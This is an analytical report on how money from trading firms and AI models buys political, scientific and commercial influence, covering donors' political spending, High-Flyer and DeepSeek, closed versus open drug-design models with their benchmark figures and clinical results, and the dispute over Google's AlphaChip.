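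Donations also buy access. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and the legislator. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to turn up when the group described those attending as donors rather than constituents. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed any decisions. A 2020 study by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for signs of such changes by comparing the share prices of companies that had donated to narrow winners with those of companies that had donated to narrow losers. The first group did no better, so investors apparently didn't expect a narrow victory to bring the donors much.

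### Decisions that mattered to the donors

Averages can hide a few very profitable favours, so it is worth looking at decisions in which trading-firm owners had a large stake.

In 2020 Griffin gave about 54 million dollars to defeat a proposal that would have raised Illinois's income tax on the highest earners from 4.95 to 7.99 per cent. ProPublica, using leaked tax records, reported in 2022 that his income had averaged 1.7 billion dollars a year, so the increase would have cost him about 52 million a year. Voters rejected the proposal by 53 per cent to 47. If his money decided the result, he recovered it in about a year. But the state's governor, J. B. Pritzker, also a billionaire, spent slightly more supporting the proposal. Griffin's savings also ended in 2022, when he moved to Florida, which has no income tax. If his spending raised the chance of defeat by only ten percentage points,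 his expected savings were less than he spent.

Yass had even more at stake in TikTok. Fortune (2026) describes him as a major investor in its parent company, ByteDance. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the app unless ByteDance sold its US business. President Trump repeatedly delayed the ban. The Keystone reports that Yass gave 16 million dollars to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, during these delays, while the administration was negotiating a sale. The timing suggests that the money may have influenced Trump, but Trump also believed that TikTok had helped him win young voters, and Yass had been a large Republican donor for years. Yass's earlier donations had not stopped large majorities of both parties from passing the law.

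In June 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, withdrew a proposal to send many orders from small investors to auction. Citadel Securities, which Griffin founded, handles more of those orders than any other firm and had opposed the plan. But the regulator dropped 13 other proposals the same day, so the withdrawal seems to reflect the new administration's general dislike of regulation more than a favour to one donor.

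Renaissance's owners made large donations to both parties but still did badly in the decision that mattered most to them, which was how their trading gains would be taxed. Senate investigators concluded in 2014 that the firm had used contracts with banks to disguise short-term gains as long-term ones, which are taxed less. In 2021 its current and former executives agreed to pay as much as 7 billion dollars to settle the dispute, about 140 times what Simons and Mercer together had donated in the 2016 election cycle.

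### Undisclosed money and informal access

Federal filings understate political spending because nonprofit organisations can pass money to super PACs without naming their own donors. CBS News found that MAGA Inc. had received at least 88 million dollars from one such organisation since July 2024. Welch counts nearly 600 million dollars from unknown sources in the 2026 cycle up to the end of August. Brunet (2026) reports in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* that the largest midterm donors have also become less transparent since the Supreme Court removed limits on independent spending in 2010.

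People familiar with Griffin's giving told the Wall Street Journal that he had put about $40 million into the midterms by July 2026, according to Political Wire's *Ken Griffin Has Poured $40 Million Into the Midterms* (2026). Almost three months later, the federal count was only $32.3 million. Gifts to state politics, which appear in state records but not in federal totals, may explain part of the difference. In October he gave $1 million to a committee for Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, the largest contribution Uthmeier has ever received, according to Garcia's *A billionaire wires to the rescue* (2026).

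Donors can also fund efforts to change the disclosure rules. The Keystone reports that some of Yass's money reached super PACs that supported a ballot measure in Alaska to repeal the state's requirements to disclose the original source of donations. Filings don't cover dinners, phone calls or jobs for a donor's associates, although the Mercers probably gained more influence from their links to Bannon and Conway than from their donations.

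These omissions apply to every rich donor. Companies that want particular rules for their own products have recently spent more than the owners of trading firms. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports that cryptocurrency, AI, technology and betting companies had put $294 million into the 2026 federal elections. That is about twice what Yass and Griffin gave. A trading firm has less reason to campaign in public, since it sells little to consumers and most voters have no opinion on how exchanges match orders.

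### Gifts to science

Simons spent far more on science than on elections. In 2023 the foundation he and his wife, Marilyn, started in 1994 promised $500 million to Stony Brook University, where he once chaired the mathematics department. That is more than twice what Griffin gave to federal politics in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 cycles combined. It is also about twice what the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of mathematics in the US, spends on the subject in a year.

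Even so, the Simons Foundation provides only a small share of American science funding. Its influence is greatest in small fields, where a single funder can decide which projects are possible. In autism research it became one of the largest funders in the country and concentrated on genetics. It paid for a collection of genetic samples and medical data from about 2,600 families, each with one autistic child, which researchers used to find mutations that the children had but their parents did not. Such a collection makes later genetic studies cheap, but researchers studying housing or employment for autistic adults still have to start from nothing. Autistic advocates have long objected to this imbalance, although public funders also favoured biology.

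The foundation shares the collection with approved researchers, and its Flatiron Institute, which opened in 2016, writes scientific software that anyone can use. It therefore has more influence over which questions scientists study than over who benefits from the answers. David Shaw, who founded the trading firm D. E. Shaw, kept more of the benefits for himself. He used profits from the firm's specialist trading systems to finance a company that built Anton, a supercomputer designed only to simulate the motion of molecules. The company used Anton for its own research, including drug discovery, and lent one machine to a centre in Pittsburgh for academics to use free of charge.

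### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

In China, profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for research into general AI. Liang Wenfeng and two university classmates founded the fund in 2015, and by the end of 2017 it used machine learning for most of its trading. It managed more than 100 billion yuan (about 15 billion dollars) at its peak in 2021. That year it invested 1 billion yuan in a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which it used for both trading and wider AI research. The US banned exports of these chips to China in October 2022. Liang founded DeepSeek in July 2023 to develop general AI, and High-Flyer funded it.

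Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was access to advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. His trading firm, High-Flyer, gave DeepSeek a large stock of chips and engineers who knew how to run thousands of them at once. This is the only step in the record that seems particular to specialist AI. The owner of a casino or a packaging company could have supplied the same cash, but not the chips or the engineers.

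After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. The final training run of the underlying model had cost about 5.6 million dollars, not counting earlier research or hardware purchases. Liang held about 84 per cent of DeepSeek, according to company records that Reuters examined, which gave him far more control than a donor has over a politician. He let anyone download and modify the models. Profits from an exclusive system therefore made general AI more widely available, although a different owner could have kept the models secret.

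Liang also gained political standing. China's premier invited him to a meeting of experts on the day of R1's release, and a month later he attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Quantitative trading, High-Flyer's industry, had not received such favour. Many investors had blamed quantitative funds for falling share prices, and Chinese regulators had tightened the rules on them in early 2024.

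### Jane Street's stakes in Anthropic and CoreWeave

Jane Street invested in general AI instead of building it. In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold about two thirds of its shares in Anthropic for 884 million dollars, and Jane Street reportedly bought about 100 million dollars' worth. FTX had held just under 8 per cent of Anthropic, so Jane Street's purchase was roughly 0.6 per cent. Investors valued Anthropic at 183 billion dollars in September 2025, when that stake would have been worth about 1.1 billion, or somewhat less after Anthropic issued new shares. Jane Street also joined that month's funding round, which raised 13 billion dollars from about 20 large investors and others.

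The shares bring little control. The Anthropic shares that FTX had owned carried no votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the company's board. Jane Street isn't known to have a board seat. In November 2024 it helped to lead a $650 million purchase of existing CoreWeave shares, when CoreWeave was worth $23 billion. The whole purchase would have been less than 3 per cent of the company, whose founders hold shares with ten votes each.

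So far, Jane Street's stakes in AI companies have mattered more for its wealth than for its influence. Sen reports that a jump in their value helped lift the firm's results in the first quarter of 2026, which left it with more capital to trade. It has also lost heavily on AI investments, as in July 2026. An investor with a small stake could still gain influence if an AI company urgently needed money and had no other source, but Anthropic has had many investors to choose from, including Amazon and Google.

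## Closed and open models for drug design

Drug design offers some of the best evidence of how long a technical lead lasts, because closed and open models are often scored on the same public tests. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 for free and restricted AlphaFold 3, and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs has kept IsoDDE secret. Each time, other researchers began building an open equivalent.

### Shape, position and binding strength

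A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, usually in a hollow called a *pocket*, and changing what the protein does. A drug designer therefore wants to know the protein's shape, how a candidate drug would fit in the pocket, and how strongly it would attach.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape by comparing its sequence with related sequences from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The model uses such clues to estimate how each pair of positions relates, and then places the atoms. AlphaFold 3 and its successors include the drug's atoms in the same calculation, which researchers call *co-folding*. They start with the atoms in random positions and move them in small steps towards a plausible arrangement. Researchers usually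 count a drug's predicted position as correct if its atoms are off by less than 2 ångströms on average, a little more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

Binding strength is a separate question, because a drug can fit a pocket and still fall out of it easily. Chemists measure it by the dissociation constant, K_d, which is the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug attached. At a concentration L, the share of the protein that the drug occupies is

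L / (L + K_d)

At a concentration of 10 units, a drug with a K_d of 100 occupies 9 per cent of the protein, one with a K_d of 10 occupies half, and one with a K_d of 1 occupies 91 per cent. A drug that binds more strongly can work at a lower dose, which often means fewer side effects.

The most accurate traditional way to predict binding strength is *free-energy perturbation*, which simulates the physics of gradually turning one candidate molecule into another, both in the protein's pocket and in water. It requires a good structure of the protein and so much computing that chemists can test only a small fraction of their candidates. Boltz-2, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released for free in June 2025, estimates binding strength in seconds.

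### From open release to secrecy

In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest whose organisers hold back newly measured protein structures until the teams have submitted their predictions. Kryshtafovych (2025) writes in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. DeepMind published the model in July 2021 but, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* points out, didn't release the code and data used for training, so outsiders could run AlphaFold 2 but not retrain it.

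When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it offered only a web server, which limited the number and types of predictions, according to IndiaAI. Scientists couldn't use the server to test their own potential drugs. HumanProgress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, quoting Nature, reports that DeepMind said this balanced access for research against commercial interests. Isomorphic was already using the model to design drugs.

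Many scientists objected that Nature had published the work without its code. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that Nature sometimes accepts such restrictions, for example because of biosecurity. DeepMind gave way in November 2024, releasing the code for non-commercial use and offering the trained model to academics on request, terms that still excluded drug companies.

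Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE in February 2026 in a self-published report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, so no journal could ask for the code. Nobody outside the company could run the model to check the results, and the researcher amorehead complained about this in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*. amorehead also warned that other companies may now become bolder about withholding their models.

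### IsoDDE's reported results

The figures below come from Isomorphic's report, as summarised in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

| Task and test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of unfamiliar drugs (Runs N' Poses) | Correct predictions | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Position of drugs (FoldBench) | Correct predictions | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
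| Antibodies (FoldBench) | Acceptable predictions | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| Antibodies (334 new complexes) | Very accurate predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Binding strength (FEP+ 4) | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | Physics method: 0.78 |
| Binding strength (OpenFE) | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | Physics method: 0.72 |
| Binding strength (CASP16) | Correlation with experiment | 0.75 | Next best: 0.65 |
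| Finding pockets | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank, an open tool: 0.51 |

The first result is the most impressive. According to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 measured combinations of a protein and a small molecule, each scored for its similarity to the models' training data. IsoDDE's 50 per cent is for the least similar group. A model can do well on familiar molecules by remembering similar ones, but a new medicine may resemble nothing in the training data.

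Antibodies are immune system proteins that companies also make as drugs. Predictions of how an antibody binds its target are scored from 0 to 1 on how well the two surfaces meet, with scores above 0.23 counted as acceptable and scores above 0.8 as very accurate. Isomorphic Labs advertises that its model, IsoDDE, achieved a 19.8-fold improvement over Boltz-2 on 334 antibody complexes, but the multiple is large mainly because Boltz-2 hardly ever succeeded. IsoDDE's success rate rose from 39 to 59 per cent when it made 1,000 attempts at each complex, so an owner with more computing power can get better predictions from the same model.

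On FEP+ 4, a set of four proteins, IsoDDE's predictions account for 72 per cent of the variation in measured binding strength (the squared correlation), compared with 61 per cent for the physics method. On OpenFE, which covers many more proteins, the two are practically equal. IsoDDE is much faster, however, and doesn't need an experimental structure.

IsoDDE can also look for pockets using only a protein's sequence. It located a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon that other researchers had recently found by experiment. It scored only 0.17 on hidden pockets in general, compared with 0.10 for P2Rank, so it still misses most of them or reports many that don't exist.

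Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who leads the work on open versions of AlphaFold, told Nature that IsoDDE was "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He added that "we know nothing of the details". The results on unfamiliar molecules impressed him most, and he thought Isomorphic must have done something new to achieve them.

High scores on such tests don't guarantee that a model picks good drugs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on 557 newly measured combinations of a viral protein and a small molecule. The models could place a molecule correctly even when they got the protein's shape wrong, but they had trouble rejecting molecules that don't bind. Older docking software made different mistakes, so chemists gain from using both kinds of software.

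### How long the leads lasted

The table counts the months from a closed or restricted model's announcement to an open model that matched it in some respect.

| Leading model | Open model | Months | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 | Accuracy on single proteins, with a model anyone can retrain |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, October 2024 | 5 | Position of drugs on a standard test run by its makers |
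| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 | Accuracy across several kinds of molecule, in its makers' tests |
| AlphaFold 3 | Protenix, January 2025 | 8 | General accuracy, in its makers' tests |
| AlphaFold 3 | OpenFold3 preview, October 2025 | 17 | Position of fairly familiar drugs only |
| AlphaFold 3 | Protenix-v1, February 2026 | 21 | Better accuracy with equal data, model size and computing, in its makers' tests |
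| AlphaFold 3 | ESMFold2, June 2026 | 25 | Better accuracy on two antibody tests, in an outside test |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026 | 5 | Acceptable predictions on one antibody test, in an outside test |
| IsoDDE | None known by November 2026 | Over 9 | Position of unfamiliar drugs, and binding strength |

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 after eight months, so the only scientists who had to wait for OpenFold were those who wanted to retrain the model rather than just use it. *OpenProteinSet* reports that on 90 protein sections from the next CASP contest, OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

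AlphaFold 3's lead lasted from 5 to 25 months, depending on what counts as a match. Chai-1 placed 77 per cent of drugs correctly on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 3's 76 per cent. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues also claimed accuracy at AlphaFold 3's level in *Boltz-1*, and they let companies use their model. Matching AlphaFold 3 on harder cases took longer. OpenFold3, which AlQuraishi's group built, is also open to companies, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Its first version trailed AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar drugs and on antibodies, as Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding* reported. An update in March 2026 included the training data, but the OpenFold Consortium described the updated model's accuracy only as competitive.

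ByteDance says the February 2026 version of its Protenix model was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 on equal terms, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). Equal terms matter because a newer model can learn from structures that scientists measured after the older model's training ended.

Boltz-2, an open model, predicts binding strength, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't. This put it ahead of DeepMind's released models in this task until IsoDDE appeared eight months later.

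OpenDDE is the first open model whose makers claim to have matched IsoDDE. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* found that OpenDDE predicted 76.1 per cent of the FoldBench antibody interfaces correctly, compared with the 75.6 per cent that Isomorphic had reported for IsoDDE. The test has 172 interfaces, so the difference is about one interface. Tamarind sells access to such models, but it also says that many earlier rivals of AlphaFold 3 did not perform as well as their makers claimed.

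OpenDDE's match with IsoDDE is much narrower than the claim suggests. Aureka AI Research's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), which introduced OpenDDE, reports a score of only 70.0 per cent on FoldBench antibodies, and its chart still shows a gap to IsoDDE. The paper makes no claim about the position or binding strength of small-molecule drugs. In early tests, OpenDDE's developers found that success with protein pairs was a poor predictor of success with such drugs.

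Open models have narrowed the gap in predicting binding strength but haven't closed it. Nesso-1, released in August 2026, reached a correlation of 0.81 on FEP+ 4 and 0.65 on CASP16, while IsoDDE had 0.85 and 0.75. Another closed model, from Genesis Molecular AI, has caught up. The company's paper *RUBY* (2026) reports 0.86 and 0.77 on the same two benchmarks, and 0.74 on OpenFE, where IsoDDE had 0.73. Genesis had only Isomorphic's published averages, so it couldn't test whether these small differences were due to chance. *STORM* (2026) rejects all such comparisons because Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its training data, which could explain any difference in scores.

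The delays in the table probably understate the real head starts, because Isomorphic may have used IsoDDE for months before announcing it. But a drug company could match it privately and tell no one. No clear evidence so far shows that data loops are making each lead last longer than the one before. On antibodies, open models were ahead of AlphaFold 3 in outside tests after about two years, while IsoDDE's reported score on one test stood for five months. IsoDDE's lead on unfamiliar drugs could still last a long time.

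### Whether private data made the difference

Drug companies have measured many protein structures they have never published, and Isomorphic had tried to get access to them. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed this out after IsoDDE's release and said outsiders couldn't tell how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now leads the non-profit company Boltz, replied that private data probably weren't essential, since his team was still making large gains with public data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, attributed IsoDDE's performance to a combination of computing power, data and algorithms.

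The question matters for concentration because rivals can rediscover an algorithm, but they can't rediscover another company's measurements without repeating the experiments.

For antibodies, the later evidence favours Corso. Aureka trained OpenDDE on public data, using only structures measured before the end of September 2021. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $830,000, not counting salaries and failed attempts. Many universities and small companies could raise that much.

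The evidence on binding strength is more favourable to del Alamo. The model that caught up with IsoDDE, Genesis's RUBY, was trained partly on private measurements, and open models remain behind. But Genesis also put a great deal of work into correcting public data, checking the original documents behind many of the records and removing or withholding 8.4 per cent of 5.9 million data points. In one case, two public databases had assigned measurements of 885 molecules to the wrong protein because two proteins had similar abbreviations. Genesis has released the corrected collection for anyone to use, so rivals can now test how much of RUBY's accuracy came from better public data.

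Private data may be more useful inside a particular drug project. Genesis tested RUBY on 22,036 measurements from projects with the drug company Incyte. RUBY's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the results and Boltz-2's had 0.45, both lower than on the public tests of binding strength. When Genesis adjusted the predictions using earlier measurements from the same experiments, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.49. The adjusted predictions were typically off by a factor of 3.4 for RUBY and 5.5 for Boltz-2.

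In this limited data loop, each round of experiments improves the next round of predictions, especially for molecules similar to those already tested. The advantage is greatest within one project and does not harm a rival working on another protein.

MSD's private data could extend Isomorphic's lead, but this depends largely on whether Isomorphic can use what it learns from the two companies' cancer project in its own work or with other partners.

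### Several owners at the front

Several groups made rapid progress in designing new antibodies within a year, which suggests that no one company had a large and general lead. In June 2025 Chai Discovery, which had released Chai-1 openly, announced the closed model Chai-2. It designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets at least one bound in the laboratory. Earlier methods had often needed thousands of attempts.

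The De Novo Antibody Design Benchmark Consortium (2026) counts five systems that can design antibodies for targets without first testing examples. They are Chai-2, Nabla Bio's JAM-2, Absci's Origin-1, Latent Labs' Latent-X2 and RFAntibody, an open system from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The companies test their models on different targets, so nobody can rank the models reliably.

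Small-molecule drug design also has several strong developers. Besides Genesis, there is Iambic Therapeutics, which began testing a cancer drug in patients in 2024 and then announced its own successor to AlphaFold 3 that December. Isomorphic may have the best structure model, but Iambic reached the clinic before it did.

Drug companies also avoid depending on one supplier. Eli Lilly has deals with both Isomorphic and Chai, and several drug companies help fund OpenFold. This competition among suppliers should leave more of the profit with whoever owns the complementary assets, as in the earlier example of three equally good tools and one company able to run the trials.

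### Deals and investment

Most of the money announced in drug partnerships is conditional. In January 2024 Lilly agreed to pay Isomorphic 45 million dollars upfront and up to 1.7 billion if the drugs reached agreed goals. Novartis agreed to pay 37.5 million upfront and up to 1.2 billion later. The two companies guaranteed 82.5 million dollars in all, less than 3 per cent of the maximum they could pay.

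Isomorphic has since expanded its deal with Novartis and added Johnson & Johnson and MSD as partners, but the upfront sums for these deals don't appear to be public. MSD will pay an upfront sum, further sums if the work succeeds, and royalties on sales, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). MSD will also develop and sell any resulting drugs.

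Investors have put far more into Isomorphic than its partners have guaranteed. The company raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, a total of $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Jensen reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026) that the two 2026 rounds were the year's largest in biotechnology. Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its valuation, so the gain to its existing owners is unknown.

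The same amount would pay for more than 9,000 training runs like OpenDDE's. Rivals can afford to copy a model much more easily than to build what Isomorphic plans around it, including laboratories, a portfolio of drugs and the means to test them.

### The clinical record

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA expects to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using both physics simulations and machine learning, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute.

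| Drug | Disease | Trial | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | Two Phase 3 trials | About 1,800 | Symptoms fell by at least 90% in over half of treated patients |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 2a | 71 | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml at the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2 | 62 | Safe, but early signs of benefit didn't last; dropped in 2025 |
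| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Phase 2a | 91 | No better than placebo; dropped in 2023 |

Rentosertib is the clearest case of AI design, because Insilico used AI to choose the target as well as the molecule. But only 18 patients received the highest dose, for 12 weeks, so a larger trial could easily give a different result.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the completed trials of AI-discovered drugs. Of 24 drugs, 21 had passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 out of 10 had succeeded. The FDA's figures for all drugs are about 70 per cent for Phase 1 and 33 per cent for Phase 2. AI may therefore be producing safer molecules, but the Phase 2 sample is far too small to show an improvement. Companies also choose which of their drugs to describe as AI-discovered.

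These drugs provide little evidence about the latest models because their developers designed them before AlphaFold 3 existed. Isomorphic hopes to start its first trials by the end of 2026, a year later than it originally planned, according to AiSeek.

### Why trials slow the advantage

Phase 1 trials take several months, Phase 2 up to two years and Phase 3 between one and four years. If finding a drug and preparing it for trials takes five years, and the trials and approval take another eight, a model that halves the first stage saves 2.5 of the 13 years, or about a fifth. The model can't make patients recover faster, and regulators still want to see whether side effects appear after months of treatment.

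Most drugs also fail for reasons that a structure model doesn't address. About 25 to 30 per cent of drugs in Phase 3 move on, and only 6 or 7 in 100 that enter trials pass all three phases. If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 70 to 90 per cent, 7 to 9 in 100 would pass all three. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would double the overall rate, but drugs often fail in Phase 2 because blocking the chosen protein doesn't help patients. To prevent those failures, a model has to predict how the disease behaves as well as how the molecule does. Isomorphic says it is building models of biology for this purpose, but it has published much less evidence about them than about its structure predictions.

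The low odds favour companies with enough money to try many drugs. If each drug has a 6.4 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, a company with ten drugs has about an even chance of at least one success. A company with 50 has a 96 per cent chance, even if both use the same model.

### Patents that outlast the model's lead

A drug patent usually lasts 20 years from filing. If approval takes nine years, the owner has 11 years of exclusive sales. US law can restore some of the time lost to trials, up to 14 years of protection after approval. A rival who matches the owner's model five months later may design the same molecule, but can't sell it if the owner has already filed for a patent on it.

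Suppose a drug would earn 1 billion dollars a year for those 11 years. At a 5 per cent discount rate, these profits are worth about 5.4 billion dollars on the day of filing. With a 6.4 per cent chance of success, the expected value is roughly 340 million dollars, before subtracting the cost of the trials. A short head start can be worth billions if the owner uses it to patent dozens of good molecules.

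However, a patent on a molecule doesn't stop others from targeting the same protein. Bristol Myers Squibb's psoriasis drug deucravacitinib, which the FDA approved in 2022, blocks the same protein as zasocitinib. Patent applications generally become public after 18 months and show the molecule's structure, so rivals can use their own models to look for an alternative. Better open models should make that search easier and each patent less valuable.

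Courts have also limited how much an owner can claim in a patent. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected patents that covered all antibodies with a particular effect on one protein, because Amgen had described only 26 of them and left others to find the rest by trial and error. An AI system could help an owner describe many more but the owner would still have to show that they work. US patents also require a human inventor, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), so a company can't name its model as the sole inventor.

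The sale of zasocitinib shows how the profit from a drug can be divided. Takeda paid Nimbus 4 billion dollars upfront for it in 2023 and promised up to 2 billion more if sales are high. Schrödinger, which supplied the physics software and owned part of Nimbus, received roughly 150 million dollars, or about 4 per cent of the upfront price. Schrödinger sells its software to many drug companies, while Isomorphic keeps its model exclusive and is developing some drugs of its own. Isomorphic could receive a much larger share of the profit from any of those drugs that succeed.

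## AI in chip design and control of the software it runs in

As in drug design, a better model can shorten the computer work in chip design but not the months of physical work that follow. Unlike drug designers, chip designers get most of the software they need from three companies, and in 2025 the US government temporarily restricted sales of that software to China.

### From circuit description to layout

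Engineers first use a language such as Verilog to describe what a circuit should do. Synthesis software converts this description into a *netlist*, a list of simple components and the connections between them. Layout software then places the components on the chip, adds the network that carries the clock signal, and routes the wires. After checking the layout for timing and manufacturing errors, the engineers send it to a factory, a step called *tape-out*.

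AI now helps with several of these steps. Language models write and improve the circuit descriptions. For example, the agent in *RTLScout* (2026) rewrites a circuit's structure and then brings in arithmetic units from a library of classical designs. Other systems choose settings for conventional layout software, place components or predict how hot a chip will get.

Researchers have argued most about the placement of large blocks, or *macros*, many of which are memories. Ariane, an open-source processor often used as a test case, has 133 macros. If each could go in any of 1,000 positions, there would be 10³⁹⁹ arrangements before excluding overlaps, far too many to try.

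### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip treats placement as a kind of game, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. It starts with an empty grid, places one block at a time, and receives a reward when the layout is finished. The reward depends on a cost score, which the system tries to make as low as possible:

cost = W + 0.5 × D + 0.5 × C

W measures wire length, D measures how densely the components are packed, and C measures congestion, which is high where too many wires need the same space. Software can estimate the length of a connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around the components it joins and adding the rectangle's width and height. Three components in a rectangle of 3 by 2 millimetres would need about 5 millimetres of wire. The chip's area is fixed in advance, so it isn't part of the score.

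AlphaChip's neural network learns over many attempts to choose positions that lead to high-scoring layouts. Learning is slow because the network receives only one reward per attempt, after all 133 decisions, which makes it hard to tell which decisions were good. Google therefore *pre-trains* the network on blocks from earlier chips. On Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the layout quality that a pre-trained one could reach in six.

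An older method, *simulated annealing*, starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that gradually falls. When T is 0.005, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37 per cent chance of being kept, but near the end its chance is almost zero. Accepting some bad changes early helps the program escape layouts that no single change can improve. Unlike AlphaChip, simulated annealing does not learn from one chip to the next.

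### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google researchers released their chip layout method, AlphaChip, in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in June 2021. They claimed that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a blind test on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. An engineer ranked anonymous layouts of each block, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts. It beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU version, 15 in another and 25 in the next generation, Trillium.

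In 2023, however, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on other designs and found that human experts and simulated annealing generally did better than AlphaChip. In 2024 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined their results with those of an unpublished internal Google study and accused the *Nature* authors of selective reporting and irreproducible research.

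Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. A Google committee had also found that the study's data didn't support its conclusions. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it in an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues also have an interest in the dispute, since they created AlphaChip.

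Their objections to the San Diego study were more specific. They said the researchers had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too early, and tested designs for older manufacturing methods. To answer these objections, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in revised form in December 2025. They used Google's pre-trained model, gave it twice the recommended number of training rounds, and added more modern designs. The table shows their results for Google's public version of Ariane. Lower is better in every column.

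| Method | Cost score | Estimated wire length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.761 | 0.94 metres | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 metres | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial program | 0.946 | 0.75 metres | About 1 minute |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 metres | Not given |

Cadence's program used a fifth less wire than AlphaChip but had a worse score, because density and congestion make up nearly 90 per cent of AlphaChip's score. Cheng and colleagues completed 30 good Ariane layouts to test whether the score predicts the quality of a finished chip. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 between the score and final wire length, 0.32 for power, and below 0.1 for timing. A system can therefore beat humans at lowering this score without producing a better chip than they do. Goldie and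 colleagues rightly point out that training targets are often imperfect, as with language models that learn by guessing the next word, but this makes evidence from finished chips more important.

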